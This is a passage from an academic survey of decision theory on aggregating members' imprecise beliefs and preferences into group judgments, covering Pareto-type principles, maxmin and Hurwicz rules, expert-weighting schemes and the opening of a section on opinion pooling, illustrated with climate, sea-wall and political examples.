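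A group that keeps the whole hull, as in this criterion, ranks as few acts as the common-taste theorem allows. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, also start from precise members but let society follow the maxmin rule. They show that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when society's utility function is a weighted average of the members' utility functions and its credal set contains only weighted averages of their probabilities. Society's beliefs are therefore imprecise only when the members' probabilities differ.

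*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* also covers a society that excludes no member's belief. If France puts the probability of severe warming at exactly 20 percent and Britain at exactly 50, the original sea wall is worth −2 to each government under French beliefs and 1 under British beliefs. The maxmin society values it at −2. The lowest value over the hull always occurs at some member's belief, so the group values each act according to the beliefs of the member most pessimistic about it.

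### Separating values from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to theorems that determine a group's values and beliefs together. How much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, while the likelihood of severe warming is an epistemic one. They see no reason for one theorem to answer both, since the best way to combine beliefs depends on the circumstances.

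Common-taste Pareto forbids Dietrich's geometric rule, which a group might choose because it fits with updating on evidence. Suppose one member gives three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the geometric rule gives about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15. The group then considers the third state more likely than either member does, so its belief lies outside the hull.

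Pivato and Tchouante's first theorem concerns only values. It uses an idea from Henri Poincaré's work on the roulette wheel. Suppose France and Britain have different but smooth probability distributions for the amount of warming. They may disagree about how likely warming is to exceed 4°C, but both will assign a probability of almost exactly one half to its sixth decimal digit being even. Their probabilities get even closer for later digits.

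The theorem applies a Pareto principle only to sequences of bets on events like these. If every member prefers one sequence to another in the limit, the group must not have the opposite preference. Given some technical conditions and a pair of lotteries that all the members rank the same way, the group satisfies this principle if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with non-negative weights. The theorem doesn't constrain the group's beliefs, because everyone's beliefs give the late digits the same odds. Evidence about the climate doesn't change those odds either, so the members can't agree about such bets merely because each lacks the others' evidence.

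Their second theorem concerns only beliefs. *Dichotomous Pareto* applies to acts with two possible outcomes, x and y, where every member and the group prefer x to y. If every member weakly prefers one such act to another, the group must too. For unambiguous preferences and a rich enough set of states, the principle holds if and only if the group's credal set lies within the closed convex hull of the members' sets. The principle doesn't restrict the group's utilities beyond the shared ranking of x and y.

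The two theorems use separate principles where Danan and colleagues use one, so a group can accept either principle without the other. Someone who wants to add up utilities and pool beliefs geometrically can accept the first theorem's principle and reject Dichotomous Pareto. Separating the principles doesn't make the hull easier to defend, since Dichotomous Pareto still limits the group's beliefs on the basis of its members' preferences. That limit seems reasonable when the group has only its members' opinions to go on, but not when their combined evidence supports a probability outside the range of those opinions.

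## When members withhold judgment: the dual of the Pareto principle

All the Pareto principles so far apply only when every member shares a preference. If Britain prefers to build the sea wall and France can't rank the two options, these principles place no constraint on the Commission. But the governments agree that leaving the wall unbuilt is not at least as good as building it. Kurata and Nakamura argue that a group should respect such agreements. A member with a credal set has a definite reason when it declines to prefer an act, because at least one probability function it finds plausible favors the alternative.

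They therefore propose the Pareto* principle: the group may weakly prefer f to g only if at least one member does. In the sea-wall case, the Commission may prefer to build or may leave the options unranked, but it may not weakly prefer leaving the wall unbuilt, because no member does.

Pareto* adds little when the group and all its members have precise beliefs. A member with a single probability function ranks every pair of acts, so one who doesn't weakly prefer f to g strictly prefers g to f. Pareto* therefore requires the group to strictly prefer g to f whenever all its members do, which is the weak Pareto principle. The ordinary principle differs only where someone is indifferent. If Ben wants cheese and the wine lover is indifferent, the ordinary principle requires the group to weakly prefer getting cheese to getting nothing. Pareto* doesn't apply, because the wine lover weakly prefers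 getting nothing to getting cheese.

### Two politicians with the same beliefs

When beliefs are imprecise, the two principles are no longer equivalent. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob (a different Ann from the one who likes wine), who compare a reform with the status quo. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform's value depends on whether state A or state B occurs, and both politicians give the probability p of state A as a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

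| | State A | State B | Expected value of the reform | Range for p from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | 100p − 70 | −50 to 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | 30 − 100p | −50 to 10 |
| Total | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Neither politician can rank the two options. Ann doesn't weakly prefer the status quo, because the reform has an expected value of 10 for her at a probability of 0.8. Bob doesn't either, because it has an expected value of 10 for him at 0.2. Pareto* therefore forbids the group to weakly prefer the status quo. But a group that weights them equally loses 40 from the reform in either state, so it prefers the status quo whatever probabilities it assigns to the states.

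The politicians' agreement is spurious in the same way as the duelists'. Ann gains only if p is above 0.7 and Bob only if it is below 0.3, so no single value of p has them both gaining. Unlike the duelists, Ann and Bob have identical beliefs but rely on different parts of the same set of probabilities.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the group counts Ann's interests double, the problem returns when her stakes are halved to 15 and −35. She still expects to gain at p = 0.8, and the weighted total is still −40 in both states. The problem also arises when the range of beliefs is narrow. Suppose both put p between 0.49 and 0.51, and a proposal gives Ann 9.9 in state A and −10.1 in state B, with the reverse for Bob. Ann expects to gain 0.1 at p = 0.51 and Bob expects the same at p = 0.49, but together they lose 0.2 in either state.

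### Whose tastes can count

The first theorem generalizes this example. It assumes unambiguous preferences and diverse tastes, as the theorem on the full Pareto principle did. The group then satisfies Pareto* if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the members', as before, and one of two conditions holds:

- every member with positive weight has the same precise belief p, and P_0 contains p; or
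- only one member has positive weight, and P_0 contains that member's whole credal set.

Part of the proof shows that the group must keep every probability that a weighted member finds plausible. Suppose France's range is 10 to 50 percent, Britain's is 40 to 60, and the Commission weights them equally but uses only 40 to 50. A project gives France 3 if severe warming doesn't come and −7 if it does, and gives Britain 0.1 in either case. If p is the probability of severe warming, the project's value to France is 3 − 10p, which is 2 at 10 percent, so France doesn't weakly prefer to do nothing. Britain doesn't either, because it gains for certain. Without the 0.1, Britain would be indifferent and Pareto* wouldn't apply. But the project loses between 0.9 and 1.9 in total over the Commission's range, so the Commission prefers to do nothing, which Pareto* forbids. Similar projects show that the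 Commission can't leave out any other part of France's range.

This is the opposite of the intersection theorem, under which the group must drop any probability that a weighted member finds implausible. But widening P_0 is not enough. If two weighted members have different priors available, whether from one shared set or two separate ones, Kurata and Nakamura can construct a proposal like the reform, in which each of the two gains under one of those priors but the weighted total is negative in every state.

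The problem doesn't arise when all members share one precise probability p. If none of them weakly prefers f to g, each expects more utility from g than from f at p, so the group does too. But if three governments put the probability at exactly 45 percent and a fourth puts it between 44 and 46 percent, the group must either ignore the fourth government's utilities or use only those.

According to a corollary, a group that satisfies both Pareto* and the ordinary principle can give positive weight to several members only if they share a single prior, which the group must then adopt. Otherwise the group must copy both the tastes and the credal set of one member. For Ann and Bob, the ordinary principle alone would let the group count both politicians and use any part of their shared range, but adding Pareto* rules this out. Nakamura's impossibility result for degrees of plausibility required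 the members to disagree about which priors were most plausible, whereas this one arises even when they agree completely.

### Acts on which tastes agree

Kurata and Nakamura respond by restricting the principle to common-taste acts, as Danan and colleagues did for the duel. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that both break even when p, the probability of A, is 0.7. Ann puts p between 0.6 and 0.8, so for her the reform is worth between −10 and 10 and she can't rank it. Bob puts p between 0.2 and 0.3 and expects to lose at least 40. Since neither weakly prefers the reform, *common-taste Pareto\** requires that the group not weakly prefer it either.

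The original common-taste principle doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that the group's beliefs stay within the convex hull, here 0.2 to 0.8. A group that adopted exactly 0.8 would satisfy the principle and value the reform at 10, although Bob opposes the reform and Ann isn't willing to endorse it.

The second theorem makes the same assumptions as the original common-taste theorem. Common-taste Pareto* then holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum, as before, and its beliefs meet the following condition. Choose any one prior from each member's credal set. However we choose them, P_0 must contain at least one weighted average of the chosen priors:

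for all (p_1, …, p_n) with each p_i in P_i, P_0 ∩ conv{p_1, …, p_n} is not empty.

The condition is sufficient because if no member weakly prefers f to g, each has a prior under which g is better. Some group prior is an average of those priors, and since the members' tastes agree, g is better under that average too, so the group doesn't weakly prefer f to g either. The condition is also necessary. If P_0 contained no average of some combination of priors, one from each member, a flat boundary would separate P_0 from those averages. Kurata and Nakamura use that boundary to construct an act that every prior in the combination favors over some sure outcome, while every group prior favors the sure outcome.

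For Ann and Bob, the tightest combination is 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob. The group must therefore find at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6 plausible. Any such value is enough, because it also lies between every other pair Ann and Bob could choose. The reform alone would require only a value below 0.7. A similar reform that broke even at 0.65 would rule out a group that used exactly 0.68.

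Kurata and Nakamura describe the theorem as a lower bound on the group's beliefs, to complement the upper bound given by the hull. How much the group has to keep depends on whether the members agree:

| French range | British range | The Commission's range must stay within | and must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 percent | 20 to 50 percent | 20 to 50 percent | all of 20 to 50 percent |
| 10 to 50 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 10 to 60 percent | all of 40 to 50 percent |
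| 10 to 40 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 10 to 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 to 30 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 10 to 60 percent | at least one value from 30 to 40 percent |

The group must keep every prior that all its members share, because if each member chooses that prior, the only weighted average of their choices is the prior itself. When all members have the same credal set, the two common-taste principles together require the group to adopt exactly that set. The upper bound alone would let two governments that both put the probability at 20 to 50 percent form a Commission that puts it at exactly 50 percent, which seems hard to justify without new evidence.

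The lower bound is much weaker when the members' ranges don't overlap. In the last row, the Commission may adopt exactly 35 percent and drop every probability that either government finds plausible. Kurata and Nakamura say that their rules never discard a combination of the members' beliefs, but here that means only that the group keeps some probability between theirs.

A group can always satisfy both common-taste principles by keeping the whole hull, or by fixing a weight for each member and averaging their sets. In the last row, equal weights give a range of 25 to 45 percent, which are the averages of the members' lower and upper ends.

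Restricting the principle to common-taste acts is also less limiting than it might seem, because a group that satisfies the restricted principle automatically satisfies *Exchange Pareto\**, which allows tastes to differ. *Exchange Pareto\** applies when we can choose one prior from each member's set so that every member would strictly prefer g to f under all the chosen priors, including the other members'. Suppose Ann and Bob both give state A a probability range of 0.2 to 0.8, and the reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 otherwise, and Bob 30 in state A and −60 otherwise. At 0.8, the reform is worth 10 to Ann and 12 to Bob, so the group may not weakly prefer the status quo. *Exchange Pareto\** doesn't apply when their interests are opposed, because no prior favors both.

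### Members who are unsure of their tastes

People can also withhold judgment because they don't know what they want. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (January 2026), by the same two economists, studies this case. Everyone accepts the odds of each lottery, but each member has a set of utility functions and weakly prefers one lottery to another only if the first does at least as well under all of them.

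Here the unrestricted Pareto* principle causes no dictatorship. If all the members' utility functions rank one particular outcome above another, the principle holds if and only if, whichever utility function is chosen from each member, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions (up to scale and zero point). When no member weakly prefers one lottery to another, each has a utility function that favors the second lottery, and the weighted sum of those functions in the group's set favors it too. Spurious unanimity can't arise from different priors, because everyone uses the same odds.

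For example, suppose two people agree on the best and worst of three outcomes but are unsure about the middle one. They value it by asking what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, would be equally good. The first person puts that chance between 30 and 60 percent, and the second between 50 and 80 percent. The group must treat everything from 50 to 60 percent as a reasonable value for the middle outcome. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, the group could settle on 80 percent as the only reasonable value.

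The paper also tests a much weaker requirement, Non-Reversal. If every member strictly prefers one lottery to another, the group must not weakly prefer the second to the first. When the sets of utility functions are suitably chosen, this requires only that at least one function in the group's set be a weighted sum of functions taken one from each member's set. Most of the functions the group has to keep are therefore needed to respect its members' hesitation rather than to avoid reversing their unanimous preferences.

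### Is a failure to prefer a judgment?

Kurata and Nakamura compare their hesitant members to voters who abstain because they lack confidence. But people also abstain because they have never thought about the question. Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgment requires an attitude toward the question, not just the lack of a belief about it. According to Masny (2020), Friedman holds that even someone who has considered a question and formed no belief about it may not have suspended judgment. McGrath makes a similar point in *Being Neutral* about rocks, which have no beliefs but aren't agnostic.

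A credal set doesn't record this difference. A government that has studied the climate and found no grounds to exclude any probability has the range 0 to 100 percent, and we would probably assign the same range to one that had never studied it. A member with this range does far less harm under common-taste Pareto* than under the unanimity rule. If it joined France and Britain, every entry in the table's last column would stay the same.

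A more serious difficulty is that a member may be hesitating over a different question from the group's. In the first example, Ann hesitates over whether the reform would be good for her. She may be sure that it would leave the two of them worse off by 40 in total, so her hesitation gives the group no reason to doubt that the status quo is better overall. This seems to me a decisive objection to the unrestricted principle, at least for groups that are willing to add up their members' gains and losses.

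Common-taste acts avoid this difficulty, but the members may still hesitate because each lacks the others' evidence. For example, one detective has correctly cleared suspect A and the other has correctly cleared B. Charging C is worth 1 if C is guilty and −4 if not. Neither detective weakly prefers the charge, because each one's evidence leaves open that C is innocent, so common-taste Pareto* forbids the group to prefer it. The group must even find plausible some probability function that gives C zero probability of being guilty, although the detectives' combined evidence proves that C is guilty.

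A defender of the principle could reply that the detectives should share their evidence first. Both would then be certain that C did it and would prefer the charge, so the principle would no longer forbid it. I find this convincing where members can share their evidence, but it means the principle is suitable only for doubts that remain after they do.

Members who withhold judgment may still have to choose. Danan and colleagues point out that someone without an unambiguous preference can still prefer one act overall or lean toward it. If Ann and Bob judged the original reform by its worst case, both would choose the status quo, since the reform could be worth −50 to either of them. Pareto* would still require the group to have no unambiguous preference between the reform and the status quo, even though both members would vote the same way.

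The group faces the same problem when it has to decide. If all the members leave two common-taste acts unranked, common-taste Pareto* forbids the group to weakly prefer either one, so no complete ranking can satisfy it. A group with a single prior can comply only if, however we pick one prior from each member, the group's prior is a weighted average of those picked. In the table, a Commission with a precise credence of 35 percent complies in the last row, and one with a precise credence of 40 percent complies in the third. No precise credence complies in the first two rows, because the governments share a range of priors. Kurata and Nakamura suggest that such a group first form its credal set and then complete its ranking with a rule such as maxmin. The completed ranking violates common-taste Pareto*, but the group's unambiguous preferences do not.

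## Groups that rank every option: maxmin and Hurwicz rules

Members with unambiguous preferences leave many pairs of acts unranked, so the Pareto principle applies to relatively few pairs. Members who follow the maxmin or Hurwicz rule rank every pair, so they agree more often, and some of their agreements come from caution as well as belief. A way of merging credal sets that respects unanimity under one choice rule can violate it under another.

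### Merging beliefs when tastes agree

Suppose the members share a utility function and follow the maxmin rule. Member i's value for an act f, written V_i(f), is the lowest expected utility of f over P_i. If the group applies maxmin to the convex hull of the members' sets, its value for f is the lowest of the members' values, as it was for Alon and Gayer's maxmin society. Now suppose every member weakly prefers f to g, and let m be the member with the lowest value for f. Then

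V_0(f) = V_m(f) ≥ V_m(g) ≥ V_0(g),

so the group weakly prefers f too. The hull and the maxmin rule together respect every unanimous preference.

The hull fails if everyone uses the Hurwicz rule instead. In the next example, member one is certain that state 1 or state 2 is true but has no view about which. Member two is in the same position about states 3 and 4. Both members and the group give equal weight to the lowest and highest expected utility.

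| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Value for member one | Value for member two | Value for the group, using the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| g | 1 | 2.8 | 9 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 6.9 |

Both members prefer f, but the group prefers g. The group takes its lowest value from member one and its highest from member two, so it ignores the payoffs in states 2 and 3, the ones that favor f.

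Averaging the members' sets with fixed weights avoids the problem. With equal weights, the lowest expected utility of f becomes (0 + 10)/2 = 5 and the highest becomes (4 + 12)/2 = 8. The group then values f at 6.5 and g at 6.4, which are the averages of the members' values. This works for any fixed weights, provided the members and the group are equally pessimistic.

Even with maxmin, a group that adopts the intersection of its members' sets can go against a preference they all share. Suppose one member thinks that states 1 and 3 are equally likely and that state 2 is at least as likely as either. The other thinks that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and that state 3 is at least as likely as either. Both allow state 1 any probability from 0 to 1/3, but the only distribution that satisfies them both gives each state 1/3. A bet that pays 3 in state 1 and nothing otherwise is worth 0 to each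 member in the worst case, so both prefer a sure 0.9. The group values the bet at 3 × 1/3 = 1 and chooses it over the sure 0.9.

This is consistent with the theorem that a group with unambiguous preferences can safely use the intersection. Neither member unambiguously prefers the sure 0.9, because the bet is worth 1 at the uniform distribution. Both prefer the sure 0.9 because they are cautious about state 1, and combining their beliefs removes that caution.

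### A set of weights over the experts

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, imagine a woman deciding whether to join a business venture that will fail if the planet warms by three or four degrees. She consults several experts, who adopt her utility function but have different credal sets. She and the experts all follow the maxmin rule. If she used the whole convex hull of the experts' credal sets, she would get the same range for the probability of severe warming, 0.1 to 0.4, whether nine experts said 0.4 and one said 0.1 or nine said 0.1 and one said 0.4.

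To take account of numbers, Crès and colleagues let her choose a closed, convex set Λ of ways to divide weight among the experts. Her credal set then contains every average that she can form by picking a division from Λ and one probability function from each expert:

P_0 = {λ_1 × p_1 + … + λ_n × p_n : λ in Λ and each p_i in P_i}.

If each of the ten experts gets a weight between 0.05 and 0.15, the panel with nine votes for 0.4 produces a range of 0.355 to 0.385, and the panel with nine votes for 0.1 produces a range of 0.115 to 0.145.

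The same rule can help the European Commission when France puts the chance of severe warming at 10 to 30 percent and Britain puts it at 40 to 60 percent. In the version where both governments assign the sea wall the same payoffs, its expected value is 10p − 4, where p is the probability of severe warming. Under maxmin, France values the wall at −3 and Britain values it at 0.

| Weight on France | The Commission's range | Its value for the wall |
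|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 25 to 45 percent | −1.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 17.5 to 52.5 percent | −2.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 10 to 60 percent | −3 |

The Commission can get the last column without knowing either government's credal set, by averaging −3 and 0 with each permitted division of weight and taking the lowest average. Crès and colleagues prove that this shortcut always gives the same result as applying maxmin to P_0. It also suggests that if the decision maker thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which, the set of permitted weights, Λ, can serve as her credal set about which one is right.

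Unanimity alone doesn't require her to use this rule for a given panel. Suppose there are two states, one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the reverse. If the decision maker adopts the intersection of their sets of probabilities, she gives each state a probability of one half. With only two states, she values every act as the more optimistic of the two experts does, so she respects their shared preferences. Crès and colleagues find her confidence hard to justify, because each expert is unsure about the state and she is unsure which expert to trust, yet she ends up with a precise probability.

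They exclude such cases with a condition called *Expert Uncertainty Aversion*. If every expert values an act f at least as highly as a weighted average of their own values for some other acts, the decision maker must also value f at least as highly as her own average with the same weights. In the example, a bet that pays 1 in state 1 is worth 0.5 to the first expert and 0 to the second, and the opposite bet is worth 0 and 0.5. The two bets average 0.25 for each expert, so each values a sure 0.25 as highly as the average. But the decision maker values each bet at 0.5, so a sure 0.25 is worth less to her than the average, which violates the condition.

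The condition deliberately applies in only one direction. If each of two experts is certain of a different state, both think the two bets average 0.5, the same as a sure 0.5. The decision maker may still value each bet at 0, because either expert could be the one who is wrong. Crès and colleagues prove that Expert Uncertainty Aversion holds exactly when she uses a set of weights. Their objection to the intersection is weaker if the experts have separate evidence, as the detectives did, because her confidence may then be justified.

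### Conflict and imprecision

Experts can leave a decision maker uncertain because they contradict each other or because each of them is imprecise. Suppose France and Britain both put the probability of severe warming at 20 to 50 percent. The Commission's range is then 20 to 50 percent, whatever weights it uses. If France instead says exactly 20 percent and Britain says exactly 50, the Commission's range depends on the weights and can be anything from a single number to the full 20 to 50 percent. Under the set-of-weights rule, conflict can therefore matter less than imprecision over the same range, but never more.

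In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2013) study a closely related rule for two experts whom the decision maker treats symmetrically, so the weight on each runs over an interval centered on one half. Crès and colleagues report that the paper also defines when one decision maker is more averse to conflict than another. The decision maker may also transform each expert's credal set before combining them. For example, a Commission that minds conflict more than imprecision might halve the width of each set while keeping its midpoint. The shared range of 20 to 50 percent then shrinks to 27.5 to 42.5, but the exact forecasts of 20 and 50 don't change, and with all weights permitted they still produce a range of 20 to 50.

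A decision maker with maxmin preferences who acts on a narrow credal set may have good evidence or may simply not mind uncertainty, and we can't tell which from her preferences. Crès and colleagues suggest interpreting the experts' sets as their information, and Λ as reflecting both what the decision maker knows about the experts and how cautious she is.

### When unanimity is enough

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, replaces Expert Uncertainty Aversion with *weak independence*, which requires the decision maker's value for an act to depend only on the experts' values for that act. If each expert's value for the act is the same in two panels, hers must be too, even if the experts' credal sets differ between the panels.

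The intersection violates this condition. In the three-state example, both members valued the bet on state 1 at 0, and the group valued it at 1. If the second member had the same credal set as the first, both would still value the bet at 0, but the group's value would fall to 0.

Hill assumes that there are at least three states, that everyone has the same utility function, and that the experts and the decision maker all follow maxmin, whatever credal sets the experts have. Under these assumptions, an aggregation rule satisfies unanimity and weak independence if and only if it is the set-of-weights rule with the same set Λ for every panel. This Λ is unique, but one panel may not be enough to identify it, because experts with identical credal sets give the same result under any weights.

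The decision maker's caution about the experts now follows from her caution about the states. Hill first shows that her value for an act is a function of the list of the experts' values, with the same function for all acts. Take two lists, a and b, with non-negative entries and a_i + b_i at most 1 for each expert. Suppose a panel has precise beliefs, and expert i assigns probability a_i to one event, b_i to a second, and the rest to a third. A bet of 1 on the first event has the list a, a bet of 1 on the second has the list b, and an even mixture of the bets has the average of the two lists. A maxmin decision maker who is indifferent between the bets values the mixture at least as highly as either, so she must value the average list at least as highly as a or b. The standard argument that derives maxmin from preferences about acts then applies to lists of experts' values and produces a minimum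 over a set of weights.

This construction needs three events, and the theorem fails with two states. In one of Hill's examples, the rule assigns each act a value halfway between the experts' lowest and highest values. If Spain joins France and Britain with a range of 45 to 70 percent, the rule gives a range of 27.5 to 50 percent. With two states, this rule satisfies unanimity and weak independence and always yields maxmin preferences, but no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. If one of three experts is certain that a bet paying 1 will win and the other two are certain that it will lose, the rule gives the bet a value of 0.5, whichever expert expects the win. Each of the three would therefore need a weight of at least one half.

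With three states, the halfway rule no longer always produces a maxmin decision maker. Suppose each of three experts is certain of a different state. A bet that pays 1 in any one state is worth 0.5, but an even mixture of two such bets pays 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the three states and is worth only 0.25. A maxmin agent never values an even mixture of two equally good bets below either bet.

Hill counts it as an advantage that the theorem assumes nothing about the decision maker's attitude to disagreement among the experts. But the theorem does assume that she follows maxmin even when every expert has precise beliefs. In that case, her credal set can be imprecise only because the experts disagree, so the assumption already rules out her welcoming their disagreement. Someone who doubts that she must be cautious in such cases has a reason to doubt the theorem's conclusion.

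Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, drops that assumption for experts with precise beliefs. The paper begins with the question of whether a decision maker should get the same result whether they combine opinions before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging these updated opinions equally gives a mild outbreak a probability of 50 percent. Averaging their original opinions equally and then updating gives it about 9 percent, because Alice loses credibility for having thought an outbreak unlikely.

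Yang concludes that the order should make no difference only when the experts agreed about every state that the evidence rules out. Given two unanimity conditions and a decision maker who never dislikes hedging, this requirement leads to the set-of-weights rule. If she may dislike hedging, it allows a larger family of rules. For example, she could value each act at the median of three experts' values. If each expert is certain of a different state, a bet that pays 1 in a single state is worth 0 to her, and an even mixture of two such bets on different states is worth 0.5, so she welcomes that hedge. But a ticket that pays 1 except in state 3 and one that pays 1 except in state 1 are each worth 1, while an even mixture of them is worth only 0.5. The unanimity conditions allow such preferences, though it is debatable whether a group should be free to have them.

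### Weights that are more or less plausible

Like Nakamura's agents, a *variational* agent treats plausibility as a matter of degree, but unlike them it ranks every act. It adds a penalty c(p) to the act's expected utility under each probability function p and values the act at the lowest total. With an ordinary credal set, this is the maxmin rule.

Hill extends the theorem to variational experts and decision makers who share a utility function with no upper or lower bound. Unanimity and weak independence now require the decision maker to value each act at

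V_0(f) = the lowest value of λ_1 × V_1(f) + … + λ_n × V_n(f) + e(λ),

where e is a penalty for implausible divisions of weight. Suppose the Commission gives France a weight of λ and sets the penalty at 6 × (λ − 0.5)². For the wall, which France values at −3 and Britain at 0, the lowest total occurs at λ = 0.75 and is −1.875. If the stakes were a tenth as large, the Commission would put France's weight at 0.525, close to an equal division. With stakes ten times as large, it would give France all the weight. The penalty doesn't grow with the stakes, so the Commission listens more to the gloomier government when it has more to lose.

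### Cautious members with different tastes

All of these rules assume that the members have the same tastes. When tastes differ, caution can make the Pareto principle impossible to satisfy even if the members have identical beliefs. Suppose that either state A or state B will occur, and two members both put the probability of A between 0.2 and 0.8.

| | State A | State B | Lowest expected utility | Sure alternative |
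|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second member | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Both members prefer the sure alternative. A group that adds up their utilities gets 1 from the act in either state and 0.6 from the alternative, so it prefers the act whatever it believes. Other positive weights don't remove the conflict, because dividing each member's stakes by that member's weight recreates the example.

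Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove a general result for a wide class of preferences that includes maxmin. If tastes are diverse and the group satisfies the weak Pareto principle, it must either copy one member's preferences or give positive weight only to members who are neutral toward uncertainty.

Neutrality is measured by comparing two opposite bets with a sure prize. For example, suppose a maxmin member values a bet of 1 on A at 0.2 and a bet of 1 on B at 0.2. The two values sum to 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the sure 1. Someone with a precise belief has no shortfall. The proof shows that every member with positive weight must have the same shortfall as the group. It then uses two sure outcomes that the group ranks equally but two members rank in opposite ways, such as a prize for the first member and a prize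 for the second. An act that yields one or the other, depending on the state, is a gamble for each member but not for the group. The group's shortfall must therefore be zero, and so must the members'.

A Hurwicz agent who weights the lowest and highest expected utility equally also has no shortfall, since each bet is worth 0.5. But with three or more states, a group of such agents can still reject an act that every member prefers. Suppose two members know nothing about which of three states is true, and an act gives the first member 1 in state 1 and the second member 1 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. Each member values the act at 0.5 and prefers it to a sure 0.45. The total is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3, so a group with the same beliefs and rule values the act at 0.5 and prefers the sure total of 0.9.

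Pivato and Tchouante report a 2021 theorem by Hayashi that covers both rules. If all the agents follow maxmin, or all follow Hurwicz, the Pareto principle implies dictatorship even when they share the same beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante also cite a 2016 theorem by Zuber for a broader class of preferences, in which agents favor an act whose outcomes are better in every state. They sum up this literature by saying that, in general, the full Pareto principle requires everyone to maximize expected utility with the same beliefs.

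Common-belief Pareto, which Gilboa and colleagues used to make aggregation possible for agents with precise beliefs, therefore doesn't solve the problem here. Gajdos and colleagues point out that restricting the principle to shared beliefs achieves little when the members already share all of them. Letting tastes vary with the state doesn't help either, because their theorem already allows it.

A group can still satisfy the Pareto principle by adding up its members' values for each act. In the two-state example, it values the act at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the sure alternative at 0.6, so it prefers the sure alternative, as its members do. But it then chooses a total of 0.6 over an act that would give a total of 1 in either state. Gajdos and colleagues note that such a group can no longer assume that an act is better whenever it is better in every state.

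How bad this is depends on whether the members can share what they win. If they can, the group should take the act and give each of them 0.5, which both prefer to 0.3. If they can't, each faces the gamble alone, and the total of 1 is a reason to overrule them only if the group is willing to offset one member's loss with another's gain. Such a group can call the agreement spurious, like that of the two politicians, because at every probability of A the act is worth at least 0.3 to one of the members. Danan and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the Pareto principle only to unambiguous preferences, which neither member has here because the act could be worth as much as 0.8 to either of them.

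### Distrusting the whole panel

When everyone shares the same tastes, unanimity also limits how cautious a decision maker can be. If every expert values an act at v or more, each weakly prefers it to a sure v, so she must too. She therefore cannot value an act below the lowest value any expert gives it. Yang acknowledges that the Pareto condition, although standard in this literature, implicitly restricts the possible models of aggregation.

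She might have good reason to go lower, since the truth may lie outside the experts' range. If France puts severe warming at exactly 20 percent and Britain at exactly 50, at least one forecast is wrong by 15 points or more. Both could be too high, and if France's is too high by 15 points, the true figure might be as low as 5 percent.

The Commission can allow for such errors by adding an imaginary expert who finds every probability from 0 to 100 percent plausible, with a fixed weight of 0.2. If it permits every division of the remaining 0.8 between France and Britain, its range becomes 16 to 60 percent. Suppose a project is worth 10p − 1.8 to each government. France values it at 0.2 and Britain at 3.2, so both want it, but a maxmin Commission refuses because the project's value at 16 percent is −0.2. This refusal violates unanimity among the real experts, but not on the enlarged panel.

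The weight of 0.2 makes the amount of distrust explicit, but it reflects distrust of forecasting in general rather than dislike of disagreement. If both governments settled on 20 percent, the Commission's range would still be 16 to 36 percent. The Commission could lower the weight as the governments' beliefs converged, but its value for an act would then depend on more than the governments' values for that act, which also violates weak independence.

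Whether giving up unanimity is acceptable depends on what the panel is for. Advisers have no claim to have their advice followed, and a decision maker who knows that past forecasts were overconfident would be unwise to ignore that record. Governments that will bear the project's costs and receive its benefits have a stronger complaint if the Commission refuses it on their behalf. The Commission would do better to show them the record first and let them widen their own ranges.

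## Pooling sets of probabilities without reference to preferences

When a panel publishes a forecast without knowing what decisions people will base on it, it has no acts to compare, but its members can still be unanimous about probabilities. They might agree on how likely an event is, or that two events are independent. Researchers who study *opinion pooling* ask which of these agreements a group can keep.

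### Averaging and multiplying

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will disappear by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 percent. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for each event A:

p_0(A) = w_1 × p_1(A) + … + w_n × p_n(A),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With equal weights the epidemiologists arrive at 50 percent. *Geometric pooling*, the rule in Dietrich's theorem about updating, works on states instead of events:

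p_0(s) = c × p_1(s)^w_1 × … × p_n(s)^w_n,

where c makes the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.438 for polio disappearing and 0.458 for it surviving. Rescaling gives about 49 percent.

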